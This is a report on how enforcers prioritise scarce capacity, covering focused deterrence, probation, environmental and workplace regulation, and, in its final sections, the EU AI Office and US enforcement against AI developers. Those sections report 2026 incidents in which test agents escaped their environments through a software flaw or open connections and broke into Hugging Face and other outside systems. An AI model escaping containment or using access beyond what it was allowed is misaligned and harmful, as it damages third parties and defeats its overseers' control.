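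None of the 24 studies was a randomized trial. Brennan, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Another Chance Fund Focused Deterrence*, argue that the studies don't justify calling the approach effective. Most had small samples, and none had published its analysis plan in advance. Cities also tended to start programmes when violence was extreme, and extreme violence usually subsides somewhat anyway, an effect called regression to the mean.

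An evaluation of a focused-deterrence project in the English county of Wiltshire found that offending fell by 90 percent among young people in the project and by 78 percent in the comparison group. This suggests that much of the fall would have happened without the project.

Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, bring the total to 50 controlled evaluations, including nine randomized trials. Crime in the treated groups fell relative to the controls by 23 percent across all 50 evaluations and by 16 percent in the nine trials. Gang programmes again did best. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd conclude that the evidence that focused deterrence reduces crime is now robust and consistent.

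Later research still finds that focused deterrence reduces crime, but the estimated reduction has fallen from 63 percent for killings in one city, to 33 percent across 24 studies, to 16 percent in the randomized trials. These figures cover different crimes and types of programme, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to bias in the earlier studies. A city planning a programme today should still expect a reduction closer to 16 percent than 63. A 16 percent cut in serious violence would be well worth having, but it is far smaller than the shift from widespread violation to almost none that the theory describes.

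### The English trials

British agencies have tried focused deterrence more than 25 times, but only four formal evaluations were public when Brennan and colleagues wrote. In Glasgow, weapon-carrying offences fell but recorded serious violence didn't. London's programme ran into so many problems that its evaluators never measured its impact.

The fourth, in Thames Valley, was a randomized trial of people under 25 with repeated knife offences or a mix of knife, violent and sexual offences. The 45 people assigned to the programme averaged 1.24 violent offences each over six months, compared with 1.73 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the programme group scored significantly lower on an index that weights each crime by its seriousness.

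Readers have drawn very different conclusions from this trial. Brennan and colleagues lead with the lack of a significant difference in violent offences. Hampshire PCC's *Future Directions* (2026), an interim report on a similar project in Southampton, calls the trial strong evidence and cites a 28 percent reduction in violent crime. This appears to be the same non-significant difference, since a fall from 1.73 to 1.24 is 28 percent. With 45 people in the programme, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size or shown a difference that large by chance.

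Southampton's own trial was smaller still, with 30 young people assigned to the programme and 32 to the usual services. After six months, arrests for serious violence had fallen by 61 percent in the programme group, but they had also fallen in the control group, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

A much larger trial should give more conclusive results. It randomly assigned 2,976 people in Coventry, Wolverhampton, Leicester, Nottingham and Greater Manchester to focused deterrence or the usual services. Delivery ended in March 2026, but there are no results on offending yet. The Youth Endowment Fund, which paid for the trial with the Home Office, expects to publish the final report in late 2027.

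Even this trial could miss a modest but worthwhile effect, so a null result in 2027 would rule out only a large one. The sample size was chosen to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction in violent offences. If the true reduction is 16 percent, that chance drops to roughly 60 percent. Also, only 73 percent of the people assigned to the programme received even one visit. If the programme cut violence by 20 percent among those it reached and did nothing for the rest, the two groups would differ by only about 15 percent.

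### HOPE and its replication

Kleiman's favourite test of his ideas was HOPE, a probation programme that Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started in 2004. Before then, probationers there could fail drug tests and miss appointments many times with little consequence, until a judge lost patience and sent them to prison for years. Alm warned his probationers in open court that every violation would now bring a short stay in jail, almost immediately. He began with a few dozen people and added more as violations fell, so that the courts and police could carry out the punishments he had promised.

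In 2009, Angela Hawken and Kleiman reported a randomized trial with about 500 probationers. Within a year, police had arrested 21 percent of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47 percent of the people on ordinary probation. Judges also sentenced the HOPE group to about half as many days in prison. Kleiman's theory had predicted that crime and punishment would both fall.

The federal government then paid for a larger trial, with about 1,500 probationers in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. In 2016, Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported that HOPE made no significant difference to arrests overall. Poor implementation is unlikely to explain the result, because the four sites mostly delivered the sanctions as planned.

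One possible explanation is that ordinary probation in Honolulu was unusually lax, so HOPE changed the risk of punishment more there than it could elsewhere. Another is that Alm may have been unusually good at convincing people that he wanted them to succeed. But people proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and nobody has tested either properly. The replication is the strongest evidence against the idea that swift and certain punishment reliably reduces crime. It is less relevant to priority lists, because supervisors in all four counties set out to punish every violation by everyone in the programme.

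### Threat, help, legitimacy or attention

A focused-deterrence programme applies several measures to the same people at once, so a fall in violence doesn't show which of them worked. A trial could test this by only threatening some gangs, only offering help to others, and doing both with a third group. None of the trials described here did this, and Braga, Turchan and Weisburd still list how the programmes work as a question for research.

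The simplest alternative explanation to deterrence is that the police removed the most dangerous people. The operation against the Vamp Hill Kings put four members in custody, deported another and sent a gunman to federal court. In a gang with a few dozen members, those removals could reduce shootings even if the remaining members were no more afraid than before.

Help could also explain a fall in violence. In the five-city English trial, 21 percent of the people assigned to the programme accepted support, while 17 percent were under an active enforcement plan or similar measures in the summer of 2025. The enforcement figure covers only three months, so the true share is higher. Even so, most people in the programme group may have experienced little support or enforcement. In an early round of interviews, almost no participants mentioned any threat of consequences for further violence. The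 researchers could interview only people who had accepted support, and these people may have heard a gentler message than the others. But if many participants never noticed the threat, a fall in violence among them would be poor evidence for deterrence.

The English sites also differed in who led them. Teams led by the police put more weight on compliance. Teams led by violence reduction units, which bring together public services to prevent violence, got more people to accept support but were less consistent about delivering the threat. If one kind of site does much better, that will suggest which approach works better, but it won't prove it, because the cities and their staff differ in other ways.

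In his account of legitimacy, Tyler argues that people are more likely to follow rules when they think the authorities treat them fairly, whatever the odds of punishment. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argues that disapproval works best when it comes from people the offender respects and leaves a way back into the community. A call-in is meant to apply both ideas. Officials explain the rules before anyone is punished, and clergy, neighbours or relatives often take part alongside the police.

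The Boston police had little legitimacy. In 1989, a white man named Charles Stuart murdered his pregnant wife and told the police that a black man had done it. Officers swept through a housing project, coerced statements and arrested an innocent black man. The police had also been stopping and searching black men indiscriminately in high-crime areas. The Ten Point Coalition, a group of black clergy, began in 1992 as a fierce critic of the police, but came to agree with the gang unit that only a few young people were driving the violence. The ministers then defended the police when they thought an operation was fair. When gang members at call-ins blamed poverty and racism for the violence, ministers answered that other people in the same neighbourhoods lived with both and didn't shoot anyone.

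Braga, Winship and Turchan argue that Ceasefire could not have started without this trust. That is plausible, but it means only that the programme needed legitimacy to run, not that legitimacy caused gang members to stop shooting. The relapse doesn't show whether legitimacy had that effect either, since the threats and the partnership with the clergy weakened in the same period.

Attention from enforcers may itself change behaviour. In Southampton, two participants wore electronic tags for several weeks. The tags were meant to deter them, but also gave them an excuse to stay away from friends who were committing crimes. A well-known threat could give the same kind of excuse to a gang member who wants to stop offending but doesn't want to look weak. That would still be an effect of the threat, though it would depend less on how likely punishment was.

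### Gangs that the police did not warn

One result seems to support the view that the threat, rather than the offer of help, reduces violence. Braga, Winship and Turchan describe a 2013 study of Boston gangs that were rivals or allies of the treated gangs but had not been through the programme. Shootings involving these gangs fell by 24 percent relative to matched gangs. They had received no offer of help and no special attention, so they were most likely deterred by seeing what had happened to the treated gangs. The programme's designers had planned for this effect when they decided to work through the network of feuds.

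Feuds could also be the explanation, though. If gang A stops shooting at gang B, gang B has fewer deaths to avenge, and its shootings may fall even if it has never heard of Ceasefire. The contagion models would predict the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study unwarned gangs that knew about the crackdown but had no quarrel with the gangs it targeted.

The 2019 review found no study in which crime moved significantly into surrounding areas, and some evidence that it fell there too. Drunk drivers in Rajasthan could avoid fixed checkpoints by driving around them, but a gang can't escape a threat against it by moving to another street.

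### When the promise lapses

Other cities besides Boston also failed to keep their programmes going. In Minneapolis, the agencies drifted back to their old ways of dealing with violence, and in Baltimore, local politics undermined the programme while it was starting up. Stockton, California, has started focused deterrence three times in 25 years, according to *Focused deterrence, strategic management, and effective gun violence prevention*. Officials designed the latest attempt as a permanent part of the city's work. It shrank during the COVID-19 pandemic but survived, and the gang members it reached were less likely to get shot and committed less violence than similar members it didn't reach.

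These programmes are fragile partly because success makes them look unnecessary. When gang killings are rare, there is little to discuss at the meetings and the officers have urgent work elsewhere. The programmes also depend on several agencies that don't answer to one another. A police commander can promise a swift response, but prosecutors and courts have to deliver much of it. In England, long court delays made the threat hard to convey to young people. In Southampton, police said they needed more staff to deliver swift justice because the same officers also had other cases to handle.

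A lapse can also do more harm than never starting, because a gang that sees a rival get away with a killing will doubt the warnings at the next call-in. None of these studies measured how much a broken promise damages credibility, or how long the damage takes to repair. Boston's experience is mildly encouraging, since the revived programme reduced shootings seven years after the original had lapsed. But many of the gang members in the revived programme had been too young to attend the first call-ins.

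## How firms respond when regulators enforce selectively

Companies should behave more like the calculating violators in the models than gang members, who often act on impulse. They employ lawyers to estimate what a violation is likely to cost, and they watch what regulators do to their competitors. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the pollution violations it sees, according to *Regulatory dealing*, and the penalty a violator can expect is small compared with the cost of complying. Yet firms comply much of the time, a puzzle known as the Harrington paradox after the economist Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in 1988.

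### A lenient group and a strict group

In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups by their records. It rarely inspects the lenient group and fines violators there lightly, while it inspects the strict group often and fines violators heavily. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

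*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) illustrates selective enforcement with two groups of firms. In each round, a firm in the lenient group has a 20 percent chance of inspection and faces a $50 fine, so its expected loss from violating is $10. In the strict group, the chance is 50 percent and the fine is $300, for an expected loss of $150. If complying costs $200, a firm that considered only the current round would violate in either group.

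A firm that looks further ahead may comply in the strict group to leave it. If a firm that passes an inspection there has a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group, complying gives it a 45 percent chance of leaving in each round. On average, it complies for about two rounds, then violates in the lenient group for five before an inspector catches it. Over the cycle it pays about $68 a round, compared with $150 for a firm that never complies and stays in the strict group. Economists call this effect leverage, because the chance to leave the strict group gets firms to comply when the fine alone would not.

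With those numbers, the firm still violates 69 percent of the time. The regulator can reduce this by making the strict group harder to leave. If the chance of leaving after a passed inspection falls to 23 percent, a firm that values each round at 90 percent of the one before still slightly prefers to comply while in the strict group. It then spends 63 percent of its time in that group, complying. If the chance falls below about 22 percent, the firm stops complying and pays the fines.

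At that setting, the regulator inspects 39 percent of firms in an average round. If it inspected every firm at that rate and charged violators the full $300, each violator would expect to pay $117, and nobody would comply. When the regulator instead treats firms according to their records, the same number of inspections produces 63 percent compliance.

However, Harrington's model takes the inspection rates as given, so it leaves out enforcement swamping. A regulator with fixed capacity can inspect half the strict group every round only while that group is small enough. Firms with very high compliance costs make this harder because they pay the fines and never comply, so they stay in the strict group and use up inspections.

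*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) adds that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and having known compliance costs, and may not hold otherwise. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of the paradox, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere. For example, it might overlook a minor fault at one plant while the owner fixes a worse one at another. Under either explanation, leniency gives the regulator leverage because it can be withdrawn.

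### Testing the model on students

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 students at Purdue University, who each made 61 decisions about whether to comply. The experiment used the inspection rates and fines given above, and varied the cost of complying and the chance of leaving the strict group after passing an inspection.

| Cost of complying | Chance of leaving after passing | Predicted to violate in strict group | Actually violated |
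|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| $100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| $100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| $200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| $200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| $375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| $375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

The clearest test of leverage is at a cost of $200. The model predicts that when the chance of leaving falls from 90 to 10 percent, the violation rate will rise from zero to 100 percent. Among the students, it rose from 37 to 49 percent. The difference was statistically significant, so the chance of leaving did affect their choices, but far less than predicted.

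Mistakes seem to explain most of the gap. Cason and Gangadharan fitted a model in which people usually choose the more profitable option but make more errors when the options are close in value. The model used a single number for how error-prone the students were, and its predictions came within 14 percentage points of every violation rate. Dislike of risk didn't help explain the results.

In the earlier example, the regulator got the most out of its inspections by setting the chance of leaving at 23 percent, where firms only just preferred to comply. But people who make mistakes would comply only about half the time at that point. A regulator would do better to allow a margin, even though firms would then spend more time in the lenient group.

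Companies with compliance departments may make fewer mistakes than students playing for about $13 each. The field evidence that Cason and Gangadharan cite is more limited. Eric Helland found that regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for three to six months after catching them in a violation, as the model assumes. Heather Eckert found that inspections at Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

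### High-priority polluters

The EPA has used a system much like Harrington's to enforce the Clean Air Act. It labels plants with especially serious or repeated violations "high priority violators". *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effects of this escalation. A working paper with the same title (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a case at a Texas oil refinery. In 2011, a worker's mistake with a valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and regulators put the refinery on the high-priority list. When it had another small release the next year, they fined it twice as much as they had for similar releases before the leak. They kept the refinery on the list until it had made two investments in pollution control, then removed it in 2013.

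The working paper uses records from 107,705 industrial plants between 2007 and 2013.

| Plant's status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter | Chance of a new recorded violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

Plants on the high-priority list had many more recorded violations, but inspectors visited them almost five times as often as plants in compliance. Some of the difference may therefore be violations that inspectors would have missed at other plants. The listed plants also differed from the others before the EPA listed them, so comparing the two groups can't show the effect of being listed.

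Blundell and colleagues instead modeled how a plant decides whether to invest in pollution control. They used plants' past choices to estimate how much plants disliked fines, inspections and being on the list, then simulated what plants would do under other rules. When the model assumed that all plants had the same costs, the typical investment cost a plant the equivalent of $480,000 in fines. Under the same assumption, being on the list was as bad for a plant as $10,900 in fines each quarter, in addition to any fines it actually received.

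Together, the average fine and the cost of being listed come to about $19,000 a quarter, so a plant would need around six years to recover its investment by avoiding them. A large company could easily afford to pay that instead. The threat deters mainly because a plant stays on the list until it resolves all its violations. Fines may also cost a company more than their face value, since it has to pay lawyers and may lose public goodwill. Surveys of plants' spending on pollution control suggest that each dollar of fines may cost a plant close to three dollars.

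The published paper estimates that removing escalation would increase pollution damage by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same. Keeping pollution damage the same would require fines to rise by 519 percent. The working paper has almost identical figures, and its simulations show why the effect is so large. Without escalation, plants with high costs delay fixing their violations, and the share of plants in high-priority status rises from 1.3 to 30 percent. The share of plants inspected each quarter rises from 9 to 20 percent because the simulation keeps inspecting high-priority plants at the same rate. A real agency with a fixed staff couldn't maintain that rate, so each violator would face less risk of inspection and the outcome could be even worse.

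These estimates depend heavily on how much costs differ between plants. When the model gives every plant the same costs, removing the escalation raises pollution damage by only 21 percent. Blundell and colleagues have good reason to prefer the version with different costs, since it much better matches how often plants made repeated investments. But that version's estimate of how many plants would end up in high-priority status is very uncertain, and no agency has tested it by removing the escalation.

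In the simulations, escalating more steeply by doubling the fines for listed plants would cut pollution damage by less than 3 percent. Fining every violator for the full harm it caused would cut damage by 13 percent, but total fines would have to be 182 times as high. The EPA would struggle to collect them, because bankruptcy law, legal caps and political pressure limit what it can charge.

Escalation moves violators with the worst records to the front of the priority list, whereas the ranking rule favours those who will probably comply. Escalation is easier to defend. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a similar approach in which regulators begin with persuasion and save severe penalties for those who don't respond. They expect people to see gradual penalties as more legitimate than penalties that are harsh from the start (St. John, Dorward and colleagues, 2025, *Using lessons from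 criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*).

### What other firms learn from a fine

A fine can deter firms that the regulator never visits, if they hear about it. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured this effect at 217 large American pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report every month how much of two common pollutants they released into rivers and lakes. Between 1988 and 1996, they committed 423 violations, and regulators issued 24 fines, or about one for every 18 violations. The fines averaged $48,000.

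In the year after a regulator fined a mill, the chance of a violation fell by 64 percent at mills across the state. At the fined mill itself, it fell by 67 percent, but the extra reduction wasn't statistically significant. Most of the deterrence came from what every mill learned about the regulator from the fine, so a study of the fined mill alone would have missed nearly all of it.

The effect was smaller than the percentage suggests, because only about 2 percent of mills violated in an average month. A typical state with nine mills would have had about two violations a year, and a fine prevented one or two of them. That is still a good result for one fine, especially if other industries also noticed it, but Shimshack and Ward studied only mills.

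Regulators didn't choose whom to fine at random. A fine often follows a bad spell, so some of the drop might have happened anyway as the spell ended. This probably isn't the main explanation, because mills' bad spells rarely lasted more than three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. A state that had started fining mills might also have become stricter in other ways. Shimshack and Ward adjusted for inspections, the economy and lasting differences between mills, but they couldn't adjust for everything a regulator might have told companies in private.

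The mills also reported their own pollution, so they may have responded to fines by hiding violations. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present and found no sign that they did. Employees also had a strong reason to report honestly, because they risked prison if they falsified the reports.

The effect faded quickly, and by the second year the estimated reduction had shrunk to 27 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits Dilmé and Garrett's model, in which firms become less cautious as time passes without another conviction. A regulator that wants to keep its reputation has to punish someone occasionally or otherwise show that it would.

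Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, even on the mills that received them. In the Lima tax trial, by contrast, cheap legal writs raised payments almost as much as firm threats did. Regulators issued only 44 such orders to the mills, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The mills' lawyers may also have been better than Lima's taxpayers at telling which documents led to penalties.

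### Publicizing violations

A regulator can increase the effect of a penalty by telling more firms about it, if those firms respond to what they hear. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the policy covered fines of at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

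The threshold allowed a cleaner test than the pulp mills did. A workplace fined $41,000 has probably committed similar violations to one fined $39,000, but OSHA issues a press release only about the first. If firms near the first workplace then improve more than firms near the second, publicity is the most likely reason. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff and found that other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance.

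That number partly reflects how little each inspection changes the behaviour of other firms. But JLC's *Study*, an article in the building trade press, reports that nearby workplaces improved more after a press release than they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. Press releases are therefore an unusually efficient way for an agency short of inspectors to deter violations.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried mainly about how their workers would react. A company that looks dangerous may, for example, face demands for higher pay or a union campaign. Press releases may therefore have a smaller effect where workers have less power. The American Economic Association warns in a summary of the research that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective, though social media might replace some of the lost publicity.

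The press releases described past punishments and did not identify which employers OSHA would investigate next, so Johnson's study shows the value of publicity rather than of a priority list.

### Priorities announced in advance

The EPA does announce some of its targets in advance, by publishing national enforcement priorities that last several years and cover particular industries or kinds of pollution. Starting in 2000, for example, it pursued one oil refiner after another over air pollution, until its settlements covered most of the country's refining capacity. This is close to dynamic concentration, since each settlement frees lawyers and engineers for the next case, and the remaining companies can expect to be pursued too. But a company in a priority industry still doesn't know where it falls in the order.

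The EPA also kept an internal "watch list" of plants that were high-priority violators and slow to fix their problems. Reporters obtained the list through freedom of information requests and made it public. Blundell and colleagues cite research suggesting that this put pressure on the listed plants by drawing the attention of local politicians and environmental groups. The EPA dropped the watch list in 2014 and narrowed the criteria for high-priority status.

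Firms outside the priority industries may feel free to violate the rules. None of the studies described here followed such firms before and after an announcement, so they can't show how large this problem is. The air-pollution records are mildly reassuring, since 88 percent of plants stayed in compliance throughout the period. But inspectors still visited compliant plants about once every three years on average, so the records can't show what happens when a regulator ignores most firms rather than just paying them less attention.

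When a regulator punishes another firm, a firm left off the list may conclude either that the regulator is tough or that its staff are busy. The pulp mills seem to have concluded that the regulator was tough, perhaps because they shared a regulator and an industry with the mill that paid the fine. A chemical company watching a sweep of oil refineries might instead conclude that the staff are busy. Continuing a few inspections outside the priority industries would make that conclusion less likely, much as garnishing a few low-ranked taxpayers might have in Lima.

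### Cigarette smugglers

The last case concerns organizations whose whole business is illegal. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016) applies dynamic concentration to cigarette smuggling in the United States, where taxes vary so widely that smugglers can buy genuine cigarettes in one state and sell them in another. A carton of ten packs carries $55.50 less tax in Virginia than in New York City. The paper estimates that the illegal share of the national market is 3.9 to 8.5 percent and that states lose about $3 billion a year in tax.

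They compare three strategies: fighting all smuggling, concentrating on smugglers who use violence, and concentrating on those who fund terrorism. In their models, targeted enforcement works better than spreading resources evenly. They also find that enforcement does more good before an illegal market has grown. This matters when a government raises taxes, because a higher tax makes smuggling more profitable. In the earlier example of the hundred, if the gain from violating rose from $40 to $50, the tipping point would fall from 50 violators to 40. A state planning a large tax rise would therefore benefit from strengthening enforcement first.

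Prieger and colleagues tentatively favour concentrating enforcement on violence, as Boston did with its gangs. Police would warn smuggling groups that using violence would make them the first target. Smugglers could then avoid punishment without giving up their income, so they may be more willing to comply than if police demanded that they stop smuggling.

The argument rests on models and on experience with illegal drugs, since no police force had tested the strategy on cigarette smugglers. The work also received funding through a contract with Altria, a tobacco company with a strong interest in how governments tax cigarettes, though according to the paper the company had no role in writing it. Cigarette smuggling isn't very violent, because most illegal sales happen quietly in shops, whose owners can call the police if someone robs them, while street drug dealers usually can't. Concentrating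 on violence would therefore do little to reduce the lost taxes or the harm to health. Its main benefit would be to keep the trade peaceful if organized crime moved further into it.

In a market, competitors can also replace a seller who is shut down. When police stop a cigarette smuggler, customers still want cheap cigarettes, and a competitor can buy more cartons in Virginia to supply them. Polluting factories don't create this problem, because when one cleans up, no other factory has to pollute more to make up for it. But competition helps an enforcer who threatens to punish violence, because a violent group would lose its customers to rivals that had kept the peace.

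## Who enforces rules on AI developers, and with what capacity

A regulator of refineries or pulp mills can usually punish one plant that breaks the rules, and runs into trouble only when many do. Enforcers dealing with AI developers may struggle even with one, because they have too few staff, the law doesn't cover what the developer did, or their government doesn't want them to act. Dynamic concentration helps only with a shortage of staff. One test of whether that is the obstacle is whether the enforcer could punish a single developer that broke a rule while all the others complied. If it could, its difficulty with ten of them is capacity, but if it couldn't, announcing an order of priority would achieve nothing.

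### The AI Office in Brussels

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has the widest powers. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own). Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, test models, order developers to fix problems and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

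The largest fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That is only about 11 days' revenue, so a developer might accept even a fine it was sure to receive if it expected to gain more by releasing a model early. In the tipping model, concentrating enforcement can't deter anyone whose gain exceeds the penalty.

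If the Commission has a serious and well-founded concern about a large-scale risk, it can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Losing the whole EU market would probably cost a large developer far more than 3 percent of its revenue.

The Commission is unlikely to fine developers quickly. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on 10 August, requires it first to open proceedings, give the developer access to the file and let the developer respond in writing to preliminary findings.

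The AI Office has about 145 staff, but only about a quarter of them supervise the most powerful models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number at 36, tportal reports 37, and a researcher cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates about 35. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the whole AI safety unit has over 40 staff, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

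Suppose a full case against one developer, including tests of its models, occupies nine officials. A unit of 36 could then run four cases at once if it did nothing else. Dagens PS reports that the job probably needs more than 150 people, and eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). On the same assumption, 160 people could run 17 cases at once. But hiring is slow, largely because EU pay scales can't match what AI companies offer. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

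The AI Office's work is also growing. On 2 December, the EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, and the office shares enforcement of the ban with national authorities. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### What the Commission asked first

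The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent two sets of requests for information, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. Virkkunen has said that it went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

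Lawyers disagree on when the requests were sent and whether they were binding. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably more reliable, since his firm represents AI developers. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. Virkkunen told reporters that every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, so the distinction made little difference this time.

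The Commission has also indicated that it will watch developers more closely if they don't sign its voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to meet the Act's requirements. It has said that it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, while other companies can expect more requests for information. Most leading Western developers have signed, but Meta refused.

This is a mild form of priority setting. A company can learn how to attract less attention, but not which company the enforcer will pursue first or when, much as the EPA's national priorities left each refiner unsure of its place in the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, but after their agents got into other organizations' computers, they were the two companies the Commission questioned further.

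### The agents that left their test environments

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment, and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's agents then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

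Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems. In each case, a mistake in setting up the test had left an internet connection open. The models got in through weak passwords or entry points that required no password.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications. On 9 October, Virkkunen told a panel of scientific advisers that agents from Google DeepMind and Meta, and agents run by independent testing organizations, had also been involved in loss-of-control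 incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

| 2026 | Enforcer | Step | Directed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Coalition of 15 US states | Demand for information | OpenAI |
| Late August | AI Office | Questions about safety and security | Leading developers |
| September | California attorney general | Investigation, then subpoena | OpenAI |
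| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 6 November | AI Office | Further questions about incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California attorney general | Lawsuit | OpenAI |

None of these steps is a finding that a company broke the law, and some of the incidents may not have been violations. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the visa applications went through a public form, the State Department processed none of them, and the model didn't compromise any of the department's systems.

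The Commission seems not to have opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by November, when Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. News reports in October had described it as investigating both companies. Virkkunen's new questions covered how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since.

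California has gone furthest by suing OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". No court has yet made findings on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

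Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions that suit alongside the agent incidents, but it is a separate dispute. The suit concerns young people's safety and mental health when they use ChatGPT, according to a headline in The News International.

### Whom the enforcers chose

Agents from at least four developers were involved in incidents. The subpoenas and the November questions went to two of them, and California sued one. Unlike in dynamic concentration, no enforcer had announced the order. The enforcers seem to have chosen their targets by how serious the incidents were and how much publicity they received. Starting with the Hugging Face attack was reasonable, since it was the most damaging incident disclosed. But a developer further down an unannounced order can't tell whether its turn will come, so it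 has little reason to change its behaviour.

The enforcers also focused on the same companies. The AI Office, the Federal Trade Commission, California and the coalition of states each have their own staff, but all spent some of that capacity asking OpenAI about many of the same events. This adds to the penalty OpenAI can expect but raises the risk for others much less. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly plans to send demands to other AI companies later.

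The choice of targets could also discourage disclosure. If the companies that disclose the most are the first to face investigation, their competitors have a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records. A company that searched less thoroughly would have had less to report, and might have received fewer questions. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

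An enforcer can use a priority list only if it can already see who is violating, as Lima's tax office could. The AI Office is short of staff to punish violators, and it also relies heavily on what developers choose to tell it. It is trying to change this. It has set up a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and the Commission is building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). They may not have long to do this, because new models may be getting harder to monitor. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports of this, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

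### Enforcers in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and competition, and can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It has sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding records about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it plans to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

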